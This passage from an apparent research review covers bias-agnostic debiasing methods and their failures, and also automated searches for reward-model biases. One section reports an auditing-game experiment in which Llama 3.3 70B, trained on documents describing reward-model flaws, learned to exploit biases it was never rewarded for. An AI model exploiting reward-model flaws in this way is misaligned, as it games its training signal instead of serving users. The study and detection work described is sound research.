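| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closes three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO, although all these methods used group labels on validation data to choose their settings. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels on CivilComments does about as well as group DRO, so the results in that column are weak evidence of how well a method finds shortcuts.

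### When the auxiliary model learns the task as well

All these methods require the shortcut to be easier to learn than the task, so that some level of training or model size is enough for the shortcut but not for the task. Sanh and colleagues removed that gap by replacing TinyBERT with larger networks. With an auxiliary model of 41 million parameters, BERT reached 97% on the HANS items where overlap misleads but only 3% where overlap works, so on HANS it had learned almost the opposite of the overlap rule. Its accuracy on MNLI was 28%, which is worse than guessing. The auxiliary model was right about so many examples, with such confidence, that BERT learned mainly from the few that the larger network got wrong.

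If a shortcut is as hard to learn as the task, no choice of model size or stopping time will separate them. Creager and colleagues' theory of EIIL has a similar limit. They prove that splitting the examples by whether the shortcut agrees with the label produces the greatest inconsistency when the reference model uses only the shortcut. If the model uses a mixture of shortcut and core feature, they cannot guarantee that EIIL finds the best split, though it still worked on Waterbirds.

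Nam and colleagues reply that a shortcut no easier to learn than the task does no harm, so nobody needs to remove it. Their digit experiment supports this when the shortcut is either much easier or much harder to learn than the task. It provides less evidence about a shortcut of middling difficulty, which a network might use alongside the core feature.

Another of their results appears to show such a case. They added effects such as fog and snow to photographs of objects, and made the type of effect the shortcut. With the mildest effects, Learning from Failure scored 43.8% on bias-conflicting images and ordinary training scored 44.2%. But they also report only 35.4% for ordinary training on the full test set, which is nine tenths bias-conflicting images. The two figures for ordinary training cannot both be right, so this result is inconclusive.

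### Hard examples that have nothing to do with the shortcut

A weak model also gets examples wrong because they are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Liu and colleagues found that the worst group made up 19% of the examples on JTT's list for Waterbirds, 9% for CelebA, 8% for CivilComments and 2% for MNLI. That group makes up only about 1% of each training set, so it is overrepresented on every list, but on MNLI its share is only about twice as high.

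Some of the other images on the list are also useful. On Waterbirds, they include many waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned but belong to the rarer class. When Liu and colleagues removed these, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every listed image for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The choice of images within each group therefore matters little, and JTT works mainly by changing the proportions of the groups.

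On MNLI, contradictions without a negation word, which conflict with the negation shortcut, were only 1.35 times as common on JTT's error list as in the data. Much of the extra weight probably went to pairs that were hard for other reasons. JTT's average accuracy fell from 82.4% to 78.6%, while group DRO, which used the true group labels, averaged 81.4% and improved accuracy on the worst group by twice as much.

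Wrong labels are a particular danger. Sanh and colleagues found that TinyBERT's confident mistakes are mostly on examples from a region of the data that earlier work had called "hard to learn", where many examples are mislabelled. Any method that gives more weight to mistakes also gives more weight to these mislabelled examples. Ravichander and colleagues' experiment showed that wrong labels can also increase reliance on a hidden shortcut.

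### Too few counterexamples, or too many shortcuts

Even a perfect list of bias-conflicting examples is of limited use if it is very short. As the share of bias-aligned images rose from 95% to 99.5%, the accuracy of Learning from Failure on the coloured digits fell from 85.4% to 63.4%. At 99.5%, only about 300 of the 60,000 training images had an unexpected colour. Group DRO had the correct labels and did no better, falling from 84.5% to 59.7%, so the main difficulty was having so few of these images, rather than finding them. Ordinary training did far worse, at 35.3%. Sanh and colleagues saw a similar decline in text when they added a token that predicted nearly every label.

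When there are several shortcuts, an auxiliary model that relies mainly on one of them makes mistakes that are little help in identifying the others. On UrbanCars, JTT narrowed the background gap from 15.3 to 8.1 points but widened the object gap from 11.2 to 13.3. EIIL also narrowed one gap and widened the other. DebiAN barely differed from ordinary training, with gaps of 14.9 points for background, 10.5 for object, and 69.0 when both cues were misleading.

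### Biases that affect only a few examples

In the standard image benchmarks, nearly every training example either follows the shortcut or contradicts it. *Rethinking Debiasing* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that real datasets are not like this. It describes bias with two numbers. *Magnitude* is how much the label distribution among examples with a given feature differs from that of the whole dataset, measured by KL divergence. *Prevalence* is the share of examples that have any feature whose magnitude exceeds a threshold.

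With a threshold of 0.1, prevalence was 100% in the benchmarks. It was 8% for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of photographs, and 15% for the link between race and predicted risk of reoffending in COMPAS, which contains a commercial algorithm's assessments of convicted criminals. Most examples in data like COCO and COMPAS are what Kuang and colleagues call *bias-neutral*, because they have no feature that reveals the label.

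The argument for using a weak auxiliary model is weaker if most examples are bias-neutral, because the quickest way to lower the loss is then to learn the task from them. The auxiliary model does well on these examples, so they carry little weight in the main model's training, even though they are its best training data.

To test this, Kuang and colleagues varied how strong and how common the colour bias was in the digit data. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set, with their remedy (described below) in the last column.

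| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With shuffled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Weak and rare | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| Strong but rare | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Strong and common | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Learning from Failure helps only in the last row, which resembles the benchmarks. Elsewhere it lowers accuracy by more than 20 points. When the bias was strong but rare, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 58.0% even on the bias-conflicting digits, which the method is meant to help. Three related methods also did worse than ordinary training whenever the bias was rare, on both the digits and the photographs with added effects. These losses are a serious practical objection because a developer who suspects an unknown bias usually cannot tell which row applies.

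The remedy is to corrupt the core feature in the auxiliary model's input. Kuang and colleagues cut each image into patches and shuffle the patches, which destroys shapes but leaves colours. For text, they shuffle the words. The auxiliary model can no longer learn the task easily, so bias-neutral examples keep their weight.

As the table shows, shuffling mostly brings accuracy back to about the level of ordinary training. Recovery was incomplete on the photographs, where accuracy with unbiased training data was 67.9% under ordinary training, 52.0% under Learning from Failure and 57.3% with shuffling added. Shuffling also requires knowing the core feature instead of the shortcut. Shuffling words leaves negation and overlap intact, but it would probably hide any shortcut that depends on word order.

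It is less certain how far these results apply to real data. COCO and COMPAS are two cases with one bias each, but a dataset could contain hundreds of rare shortcuts that together appear in most of its examples. Gururangan and colleagues found that even the words most indicative of a label in natural language inference data are fairly rare, which is consistent with this possibility.

Studies disagree about whether JTT helps on MNLI. Kuang and colleagues report that it lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0%, whereas Liu and colleagues report an increase from 67.9% to 72.6%. JTT's accuracy is almost the same in both studies, so the disagreement comes from the baselines. A well-trained baseline can apparently do better than a debiased model, which makes gains over weaker baselines hard to interpret.

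### Two recent methods

Zheng, Ye and Zhang, in *ShortcutProbe*, use the mistakes of a fully trained model and do not need to catch it at the right moment. Their method has three steps:

1. They run the model on held-out examples and keep those on which it is most confident.
2. For each class, they compare examples that the model correctly assigns to it with examples that it wrongly assigns to it. They look for a few directions in the model's internal representation that are enough on their own to produce the shared prediction. Whatever an actual waterbird and a landbird mistaken for one have in common is a candidate shortcut.
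3. They retrain only the final layer, minimising its ordinary loss divided by its loss on the candidate shortcuts alone. The layer has to classify whole examples correctly while becoming unable to classify from the shortcuts.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 67.0% to 74.3% on MNLI, without shortcut labels at any stage. On MNLI, average accuracy stayed at about 82%, so the method seems to avoid much of the harm that JTT does by overweighting hard examples. It is better suited to data with several shortcuts because it can look for several directions at once. This fits Alavi's finding that it reduced both gaps on UrbanCars.

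Some of ShortcutProbe's benefit, however, has little to do with finding shortcuts. On a set of chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned directions with random ones, and the results were still better than retraining with no directions. The method also depends on the model making mistakes on the held-out data. When Zheng and colleagues used training images from Waterbirds instead, it barely helped, because the model already classified most of them correctly. If a shortcut works on every held-out example, the method cannot find it.

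Zhao and Zhang's method is aimed more directly at data with very few counterexamples. They first train a model on a random 10% of the data. They then keep the half of all examples in each class that this model classifies most confidently, which removes most bias-conflicting examples. They train a new model on the examples they kept and repeat the selection, usually three times. Each model relies on the shortcut more than the last. They use the final biased model to sort the training data into cells by predicted and true class, and give each cell its own weight.

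These weights go well beyond balancing the data. Suppose two classes have 1,000 images each, and the biased model gets 950 right and 50 wrong in both. Zhao and Zhang's formula counts each misclassified image 361 times as much as a correctly classified one, although a factor of 19 would balance the cells. In the weighted data, the shortcut therefore points to the wrong answer 95% of the time. Zhao and Zhang defend going beyond balance by arguing that the large cells contain more varied examples.

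When only 0.5% of examples conflicted with the bias, the method reached 89.0% on coloured digits, compared with 63.1% for group DRO with labels and 52.5% for Learning from Failure. On the photographs with added effects, the figures were 55.3%, 33.4% and 28.6%. A shortage of counterexamples is therefore less of a barrier than the older results suggested.

The method also handles multiple shortcuts better. On UrbanCars, it reduced the gap for images where both cues mislead from 69.2 to 4.9 points, the background gap to 4.2 and the object gap to 7.4. Accuracy on the training mix fell from 97.6% to 93.0%. Li and colleagues' ensemble, which required knowledge of each shortcut's type, did about as well on images where both cues mislead and had 96.7% accuracy on the training mix.

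Both methods still need the trained model to make mistakes that reveal the shortcut. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that this signal is weaker when the pattern of bias is less regular, as in CelebA, where only one group is small. Neither method was tested on the sparse biases that Kuang and colleagues constructed. Zhao and Zhang's method seems more likely to struggle with them, because it puts bias-neutral examples that the biased model classifies correctly in the same cell as the bias-aligned ones and gives them the same tiny weight.

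## Letting a model name the biases

A weak model's mistakes can reveal which examples conflict with a shortcut, but they do not identify the shortcut. Another approach uses a language model or a search to propose candidate biases automatically, then removes them with a known-bias method. How well this finds biases people don't already know depends largely on the information available to the proposing model.

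### Proposals based on the images

The method of Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *MAVias*, works from the training images:

1. An image-tagging model with a vocabulary of more than 4,000 tags lists what is visible in each image. For a car, the tags might include "sedan", "road", "forest" and "hydrant".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, picks out the tags that are irrelevant to the class, such as "forest" and "hydrant".
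3. A vision-language model turns each image's irrelevant tags into one embedding, a list of numbers that represents their combined meaning.
4. A small extra layer converts this embedding into a score for each class. Training adds these scores to the main model's scores and minimises the usual loss on the sum. Afterwards, the developers discard the extra layer.

Adding the scores amounts to a product of experts, with the extra layer as the bias-only model. Unlike Clark and colleagues' bias-only model, the extra layer trains at the same time as the main model, so Sarridis and colleagues add a term to the loss that keeps the two sets of scores in proportion. They recommend a different proportion for more heavily biased data, so a developer facing unknown biases would have to find the right proportion by trial and error.

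On UrbanCars, the car images with a background shortcut and an object shortcut, MAVias reached 84.4% worst-group accuracy. JTT, the best of the five other methods compared, reached 69.0%. But the groups in this test came from MAVias's own tags. Sarridis and colleagues took the irrelevant tags on which an ordinary model did unusually well and split each class by whether an image had them. If the tagger's vocabulary doesn't include a shortcut, or GPT-4o labels the shortcut as part of the class, the method cannot remove it and this test cannot detect it.

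Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that Sarridis and colleagues describe briefly, extracts the keywords shared by the captions of images that a trained classifier got wrong. If the captions of misclassified waterbirds often included "bamboo", for example, we would suspect the background. The keywords come from actual failures, whereas MAVias's tags include many harmless features. But Bias-to-Text is designed to find the main source of bias, so it may miss weaker ones, and it can't detect a shortcut that causes no errors on the available images.

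### Proposals based on class names

Two other methods propose biases without using images. Both work on CLIP, which represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a waterbird" and choosing the most similar one. RoboShot, from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), uses a language model to list which features help to identify a class and which are misleading. RoboShot turns these features into directions in CLIP's space, then removes the misleading directions and strengthens the helpful ones.

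In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) give a language model only the class names and ask what tends to accompany each class. The model then describes a scene for every combination of class and attribute, such as a landbird by a lake. PRISM uses these descriptions to learn a projection, a transformation of CLIP's space. The projection brings descriptions of the same class together even if their attributes differ, and keeps descriptions of different classes apart even if they share an attribute.

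A simpler version, PRISM-mini, removes the attributes' directions without any training. If the columns of a matrix *A* are the embeddings of the proposed attributes, the projection is

*P* = *I* − *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ

With a single attribute, this is the same correction that Fein and colleagues applied to a reward model's internal state.

Molahasani and colleagues explain that a language model can guess biases because it learns to predict the next word from a huge amount of text. If "camel" and "desert" often occur together, it learns the association whether or not deserts define camels. They assume that the biases in images have counterparts in text. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, where the background shortcut is easy to guess from the class names. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested PRISM on that dataset in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* and found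 that it raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 39.6% to 67.9%.

### Worse than no debiasing

The results on UrbanCars were very different. Mertia and colleagues kept CLIP frozen and classified its image features either with a linear classifier trained on the biased data or by their similarity to sentences. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both the background and the object mislead.

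| Method | Who names the biases | Linear classifier | Similarity to sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | Nobody | 38.71% | 0.00% |
| RoboShot | Language model | 8.06% | 0.00% |
| PRISM-mini | Language model | 11.29% | 6.45% |
| PRISM-mini | Researchers, correctly | 20.97% | 9.68% |
| PRISM | Language model | 3.23% | 1.61% |
| PRISM | Researchers, correctly | 17.74% | 30.65% |
| FairerCLIP | Researchers, correctly | 8.06% | 58.06% |

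With a linear classifier, every debiasing method in the table did worse than no debiasing. PRISM improved when given the true biases but still scored 21 points below the plain classifier. The scores are all multiples of 1/62, which implies that the worst group has 62 images. The plain classifier therefore got 24 of them right, PRISM got 2, and PRISM with the true biases got 11. These differences are too large to be mostly chance, even with so few images.

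One of the two reasons Mertia and colleagues give is that a language model's suggestions reflect what is usual in the world. They can include the fact that certain cars appear on country roads, but general knowledge would not reveal an artefact of how a dataset was made. The second shortcut is such an artefact, because it exists only where Li and colleagues pasted objects into the images.

This explains why supplying the true biases helped, but probably not why PRISM did so badly without them. If the language model had identified the background and missed only the object, accuracy should have fallen less when the background was misaligned. Instead, the worst accuracy fell by a similar amount for a misaligned background (from 68.55% to 32.30%) and a misaligned object (from 65.32% to 33.10%). PRISM's overall accuracy also fell to 61.49%, about 20 points below the plain classifier's. The projection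 seems to have removed much of the information about the cars themselves.

The other reason is that the two biases overlap in CLIP's space. The cosine similarity between their directions is 0.58, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Mertia and colleagues argue that removing one direction leaves part of the other, which the classifier then uses. The arithmetic is simple. If *u* and *v* are the two directions, each of length one, removing *u* from *v* leaves

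*v* − 0.58*u*, whose length is √(1 − 0.58²) ≈ 0.81

Removing the background direction would therefore leave about four fifths of the object direction, whereas all of it would remain if the two were unrelated. The overlap also cannot explain why PRISM-mini fails with the true biases, because PRISM-mini's formula completely removes every direction in *A*, however much they overlap.

More likely, the directions taken from text poorly match what the image features contain, or they overlap with the classes. The classes here are called "urban car" and "country car", and the backgrounds are also urban and country. Mertia and colleagues suggest that removing several directions can also remove useful class information.

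Naming the biases correctly can still help a lot with a different method. FairerCLIP, which makes the features less statistically dependent on a bias that a person has named, reached 58.06% when it classified by similarity to sentences, well above the plain linear classifier. But FairerCLIP failed badly when it used a linear classifier itself.

### Separating similar pairs without naming anything

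Mertia and colleagues' alternative uses only the images and their class labels. In CLIP's space, two UrbanCars images with the same class and background have an average similarity of 0.630. The average falls to 0.589 when only the background differs and to 0.584 when only the class differs, so a different background lowers similarity about as much as a different type of car. If two images from different classes are still very similar, they probably share a shortcut.

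The training data confirms this. A random urban car and a random country car have the same kind of background only if exactly one is an exception to the usual pattern, which happens 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. The probability is the same for the object, so only 18.1% of such pairs share at least one shortcut. Among the 986 most similar pairs out of 16 million, 94.8% share at least one.

The method learns a linear map of the features that pushes these pairs apart. It also pulls together same-class images that are unusually dissimilar. If *s* is the similarity of a pair after the map, the loss is

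average over different-class pairs of max(0, *s* − *m*₁) + average over same-class pairs of max(0, *m*₂ − *s*)

Each pair stops affecting the map once its similarity passes the margin, *m*₁ or *m*₂. The researchers then train a linear classifier on the transformed features. In a single run, worst-group accuracy was 83.87% with both parts of the loss, 48.39% with only the pushing part and 6.45% with only the pulling part.

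The main result is 81.18% on the worst group, compared with 61.29% for SEM, the best competing method, which also needs no named bias. The main results table gives this figure, averaged over three runs, both for the linear classifier and for classifying by similarity to sentences. For the same dataset, the supplement gives a similar 83.87% with the linear classifier, from a single run, but only 66.13% with sentence similarity. The standard deviation in the main table is 2.28 points, so none of its three runs can be more than about 3 points from the average, and the 66.13% must come from a different set-up or a mistake.

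SEM's 61.29% also comes from similarity to sentences, so on that measure the advantage is 20 points in the main table and 5 points, or about three images, in the supplement. The result with the linear classifier is more secure, and it is still more than twice the plain classifier's score. The gain in overall accuracy is less certain, because the paper reports the plain classifier's overall score as both 81.18% and 83.87%.

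The choice of encoder matters as much as the debiasing. A plain linear classifier on DINOv3, a newer model trained only on images, scored 80.65% on the worst group with no debiasing. Mertia and colleagues' method raised that to 83.87%, which amounts to two more images classified correctly.

### Searching a reward model for biases

A reward model is easier to search than an image dataset, because anyone who can run it can edit a response and see how the score changes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a search around this:

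1. They generate prompts on a topic, sample responses from several language models and score them. A language model looks at the scored responses and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, so as not to steer it towards famous ones.
2. For each candidate feature, another model rewrites responses to include it while changing as little else as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the versions as a stand-in for human judges. The feature counts as a bias if it raises the average score but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time.
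3. A language model writes variations on the strongest candidates, and the cycle repeats.
4. The researchers retest the survivors on new prompts, using three different models for the rewriting, and discard any that people would not object to.

A search of Skywork-V2-8B, then top of a leading reward-model benchmark, covered 20 topics. It produced 17 candidate biases from seven of them, and ten held up on a final set of unseen prompts. One was a preference, on political questions, for three spaces between words instead of one. None of the sampled responses had triple spaces, but one had a typo, which led the search to propose spelling errors, then doubled words, then extra spacing and finally triple spaces. The reward model penalized spelling errors and doubled words, so a search that stopped at the initial proposals would have missed the bias.

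The reward model also gave higher scores to responses with unsourced quotations from officials, which led Wang and colleagues to test invented details about events that never happened. The invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with them only 15.6% of the time.

Biases can also depend on the kind of prompt. Formatting an answer as a list had almost no effect on the score across a broad mix of prompts (+0.02), but raised it by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A list of known biases may therefore need to include the kind of prompt each one applies to.

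To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted three biases in a reward model, favoring openings like "Sure", section headers and lists. The proposal step could still find the first bias when other influences on the score were much stronger, but they did not test this for the other two. The step worked much less well when the feature was very rare or very common among the responses. They conclude that they probably missed no obvious and widespread bias in Skywork-V2-8B, but that others remain. The planted biases were all easy to describe, so the test provides little evidence about stranger ones.

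The search also misses irrelevant features that both the judge and the reward model favour. It counts a feature as a bias only when the two disagree, so it treats a shared preference as legitimate. Such agreement is plausible, since Marioriyad found that language models acting as judges favour answers labelled as an expert's.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) trains a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. It checks each explanation by adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower the score. After training on the results of these checks, the model's explanations passed both checks 38 to 48% of the time, compared with 35 to 38% for GPT-4o. About 25% would pass if edits moved scores up or down at random. Most individual explanations are still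 unreliable, since more than half fail at least one check.

From 50 pairs of responses, followed by filtering, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B:

- padding;
- polished language;
- repeating the user's details;
- covering neighbouring topics;
- decisive wording;
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

Several of these biases are familiar, which is less surprising because the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward-model flaws, one from Bharadwaj and colleagues. The last is more interesting because it is nearly the opposite of the bias against expressed doubt that Fein and colleagues found in other reward models.

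He and colleagues then added these features to rejected responses and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better ones. Its accuracy on a benchmark of reward-model flaws rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so naming the biases accounts for only about 2.5 of the 8.5 points. On a second benchmark, it accounts for 4.4 of the 5.5 points gained. The model also improved on faulty reasoning, which is not among the six named biases, reaching 84.3% accuracy compared with 79.3% after ordinary training.

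Some recent methods still work from a fixed list of biases. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, edits a reward model using predefined attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

### How much the named features leave out

The number of biases a search has found doesn't show how many remain. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) give a rough estimate for the human preferences that reward models train on. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the difference between two responses using a few recurring features. Theirs has 32 features per dataset, and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at example pairs and describes each feature in words. A regression then measures how much each feature affects people's choices, with length held constant.

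Without a predefined list of biases, the method found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in data from LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbot answers. Users often voted for toxic content instead. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, which improved a reward model's safety score by 37% without reducing its general performance.

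Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting people's choices. The features therefore miss about a third of what a reward model can learn from the data. That third includes real differences in quality that are hard to capture with a few features, but it could also include many unnamed shortcuts.

The method also cannot find a preference about a feature that never varies in the data. If both responses in every pair are formal, the data contains no evidence about formality, yet a reward model trained on it will still give an informal response some score. A policy could drift towards informal responses during training.

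Automation therefore shortens the list of unknown biases. The search found triple spaces without a hint, and a person would be unlikely to propose them. But the biases found this way are mostly features that a language model can describe in a short phrase and that a second model recognises as undesirable. Using a language model to list biases helps most when it examines the data or tests the reward model. When it works from class names alone, it mainly supplies associations that people already know.

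### A policy that has read the list

A policy may also learn to use biases that its training never rewarded. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt a model that Marks and colleagues had made for an exercise in which four human teams investigated its hidden objective. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places or encouragement to vote. They then trained it on pairs of responses to favour the one that used more of these biases, but excluded every example involving any of five particular biases.

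This second stage also made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often. Training it only to imitate high-scoring responses did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned something more general than a set of separate habits, so it could exploit a flaw it had only read about.

The documents, however, described every bias, including the held-out ones. The score also came from another model that counted how many biases a response used, not from a real reward model with these flaws. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can exploit a described bias without being rewarded for it, but not that it can discover one by itself.

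Sheshadri and colleagues also looked inside the model for a sign of this behaviour and found one internal feature that was active when the model recommended films, quoted the populations of countries or urged people to vote. A shared signal like this could in principle expose a bias that nobody has listed, but in the original Llama model the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. The researchers knew which biases they had planted and are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

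## What every method must still assume

A bias-agnostic method needs a general rule for identifying shortcuts, such as treating whatever a weak model learns first as a shortcut. Any such rule is an assumption that the training data cannot confirm, because two tasks with different core features can produce the same data.

### Two worlds with identical training data

A dataset with two possible labels could have two features, A and B, that agree with each other and with the label in every example. In the drawings of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, A could be the shape and B the position. In the A-world, A is the core feature and B is a shortcut, and in the B-world these roles are reversed.

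1. The training data has the same distribution in both worlds.
2. A training algorithm has only this data to work from, so it produces the same classifier in both.
3. After training, examples appear on which A and B disagree. The right answer follows A in the A-world and B in the B-world.
4. The classifier gives each of these examples one answer. If it gets 80% of them right in the A-world, it gets 20% right in the B-world.

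Every algorithm's accuracy on these examples is 50% or lower in at least one of the worlds, and more training data of the same kind does not change this.

Real datasets usually contain some bias-conflicting examples. If the core feature always determined the label, a single example on which A and B disagree would reveal which of them is the core feature. But labels are often noisy, and Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* that even many such examples may then not be enough to identify it. Their example uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The data comes in equal parts from two sources, and the table shows how often each feature agrees with the label.

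| Core feature | Shape, source 1 | Shape, source 2 | Colour, source 1 | Colour, source 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Colour | 80% | 70% | 85% | 85% |

The two rows are indistinguishable if nobody records the source. In both, shape is right 75% of the time, colour is right 85% of the time, and the two disagree on 32.5% of the examples. Lin and colleagues trained several methods on each version and tested them on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

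| Method | Shape is core | Colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, given the sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Colour is the shortcut in one version and the core feature in the other, but ordinary training relies on it in both because it predicts the label better. EIIL assumes that the feature its reference model relies on is the shortcut, so it does well in the first version and badly in the second. Only the method that was given the sources does well in both.

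Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that, for any data generated by a process of this kind, a different process with different core features would produce the same data. Bias-agnostic methods can still work in practice, but their success depends on an assumption that happens to fit the task. People rarely notice the ambiguity because they know from the task description that a digit's colour is irrelevant.

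Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective*, show that the correct weight for an example is one divided by the probability of its class given the shortcut. When the shortcut is unknown, they substitute the probability from a deliberately biased classifier. They explicitly assume that this classifier uses only the shortcut, which makes the substitution reasonable. If the classifier gives an example's class a probability of 5%, the example gets a weight of 20. If the classifier has also learned some of the core feature and gives the same class 80%, the weight is only 1.25, and the method treats a valuable counterexample as an ordinary one.

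### Features that stay reliable across environments

The digits show what extra information can do. With the sources recorded, the core feature is the one whose relation to the label stays the same in both. Invariance methods look for features of this kind across *environments*, which are parts of the data collected under different conditions, such as X-rays from different hospitals. The best known is *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019. It learns a representation of the input and a classifier that uses it:

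minimise the average loss over all environments, subject to the classifier being the best possible one for that representation in every environment

A representation that includes the colour of the digits violates this condition, because the best way to use colour differs between a source where it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time and one where it does so 90% of the time.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs. They assume unlimited data, a known environment for each example, and normally distributed features whose mean depends on the label. In the linear case, IRM finds exactly the core features if there are more environments than shortcut dimensions. Otherwise, the best solution to IRM's optimization problem uses shortcuts and has lower training loss than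 a classifier using only the core features.

Shortcuts can survive because a combination of them may look stable even if none of them is stable alone. Suppose X-rays from two hospitals have two shortcuts, a metal token and the brightness of the scan, with the same amount of random variation in each. At one hospital, the token differs by 3 units between sick and healthy patients and brightness by 1. At the other, the token differs by 1 and brightness by 3. IRM would reject either feature by itself but accept their sum, which differs by 4 units at both hospitals. Data from a third hospital where neither feature is informative would show that the sum is unstable too. Each new environment rules out one such combination, so a dataset with hundreds of independent shortcuts would need hundreds of environments. Developers do not know how many unknown shortcuts there are, so they cannot tell whether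 they have enough environments.

The nonlinear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that behaves like the ideal one on nearly all the training data and almost satisfies IRM's condition. In environments that differ enough from those in training, it relies on shortcuts as an ordinary model does. If the shortcuts' relation to the label reverses there, it can be wrong on more than 95% of examples. This proves that IRM's objective permits such a classifier, though not that training would find it. A low value of the objective therefore doesn't guarantee good behaviour in new environments.

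### Side information that can replace environment labels

Lin and colleagues' method, also called ZIN, needs no environment labels but requires some other information about each example, such as when or where someone recorded it. A small network uses this side information to divide the data into environments, choosing the division that makes the current features look least stable. The main model then learns features that hold up under that division. Under some technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the core features if the side information meets two conditions, and that it can fail if either is broken:

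- **Core features stay stable.** Once the core features are known, no division based on the side information helps to predict the label.
- **Every shortcut can be exposed.** For each shortcut, some division based on the side information changes its relation to the label.

The conditions also explain why the inputs and labels cannot serve as side information. If a method can divide the data by label, it can put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. Every feature's relation to the label then looks unstable, including the core feature's. EIIL chooses a group for each training example separately, so it can do the same, and Lin and colleagues prove that this breaks the condition on core features.

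Their experiments show how much ZIN depends on the choice of side information. In one, models had to tell whether a celebrity was smiling, with gender as the shortcut. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6% both with ordinary training and with ZIN using one other attribute as side information. ZIN reached 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven, while IRM, which used the gender labels, reached 75.0%. On satellite data about land cover, ZIN did better with location (66.1%) than with climate (62.5%), apparently because climate helps predict land cover directly and so violates the condition on core features.

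ZIN therefore does not need a list of shortcuts, but developers need to know enough about the task to judge whether a variable is suitable. To test the condition on core features, they would have to know what those features are. The side information must also expose every shortcut, which is hard to check for shortcuts nobody has thought of.

### Treating every word as a shortcut

Another option is to decide in advance that a whole class of features is spurious. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in language understanding no single word should reveal the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a *competency problem* if, for every individual feature, all labels are equally likely among the examples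 that contain it. By this standard, any correlation between a single word and a label in the data is an artefact.

This removes the need for a list of suspicious words, and it provides a test. Gardner and colleagues model human bias as a chance *r* that a data collector discards an example where the word appears with the "wrong" label. With two labels, the word then appears with the favoured label in this proportion of cases:

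1 / (2 − *r*)

If *r* is 10%, the proportion is 52.6%. Collecting more data in the same way does not bring it back to 50% and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. With a threshold strict enough for a vocabulary of 28,000 words, the imbalance becomes statistically significant once the word has appeared about 9,000 times.

In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found far more words that correlate with a label than earlier searches had. Besides obvious cues such as "nobody", they include "for" and "to" for neutral pairs and "there" and "near" for entailment. Models learned these correlations. Given a single word as input, a model trained on SNLI assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly associated with that label than when it was not. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, so the effect in full sentences may be smaller.

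Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words removes too little. Their example is a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word appears once with each label, yet a model can memorise the word pairs and then misclassify "not very good". Balancing single words would also not necessarily remove word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests, because overlap is a relation between two sentences.

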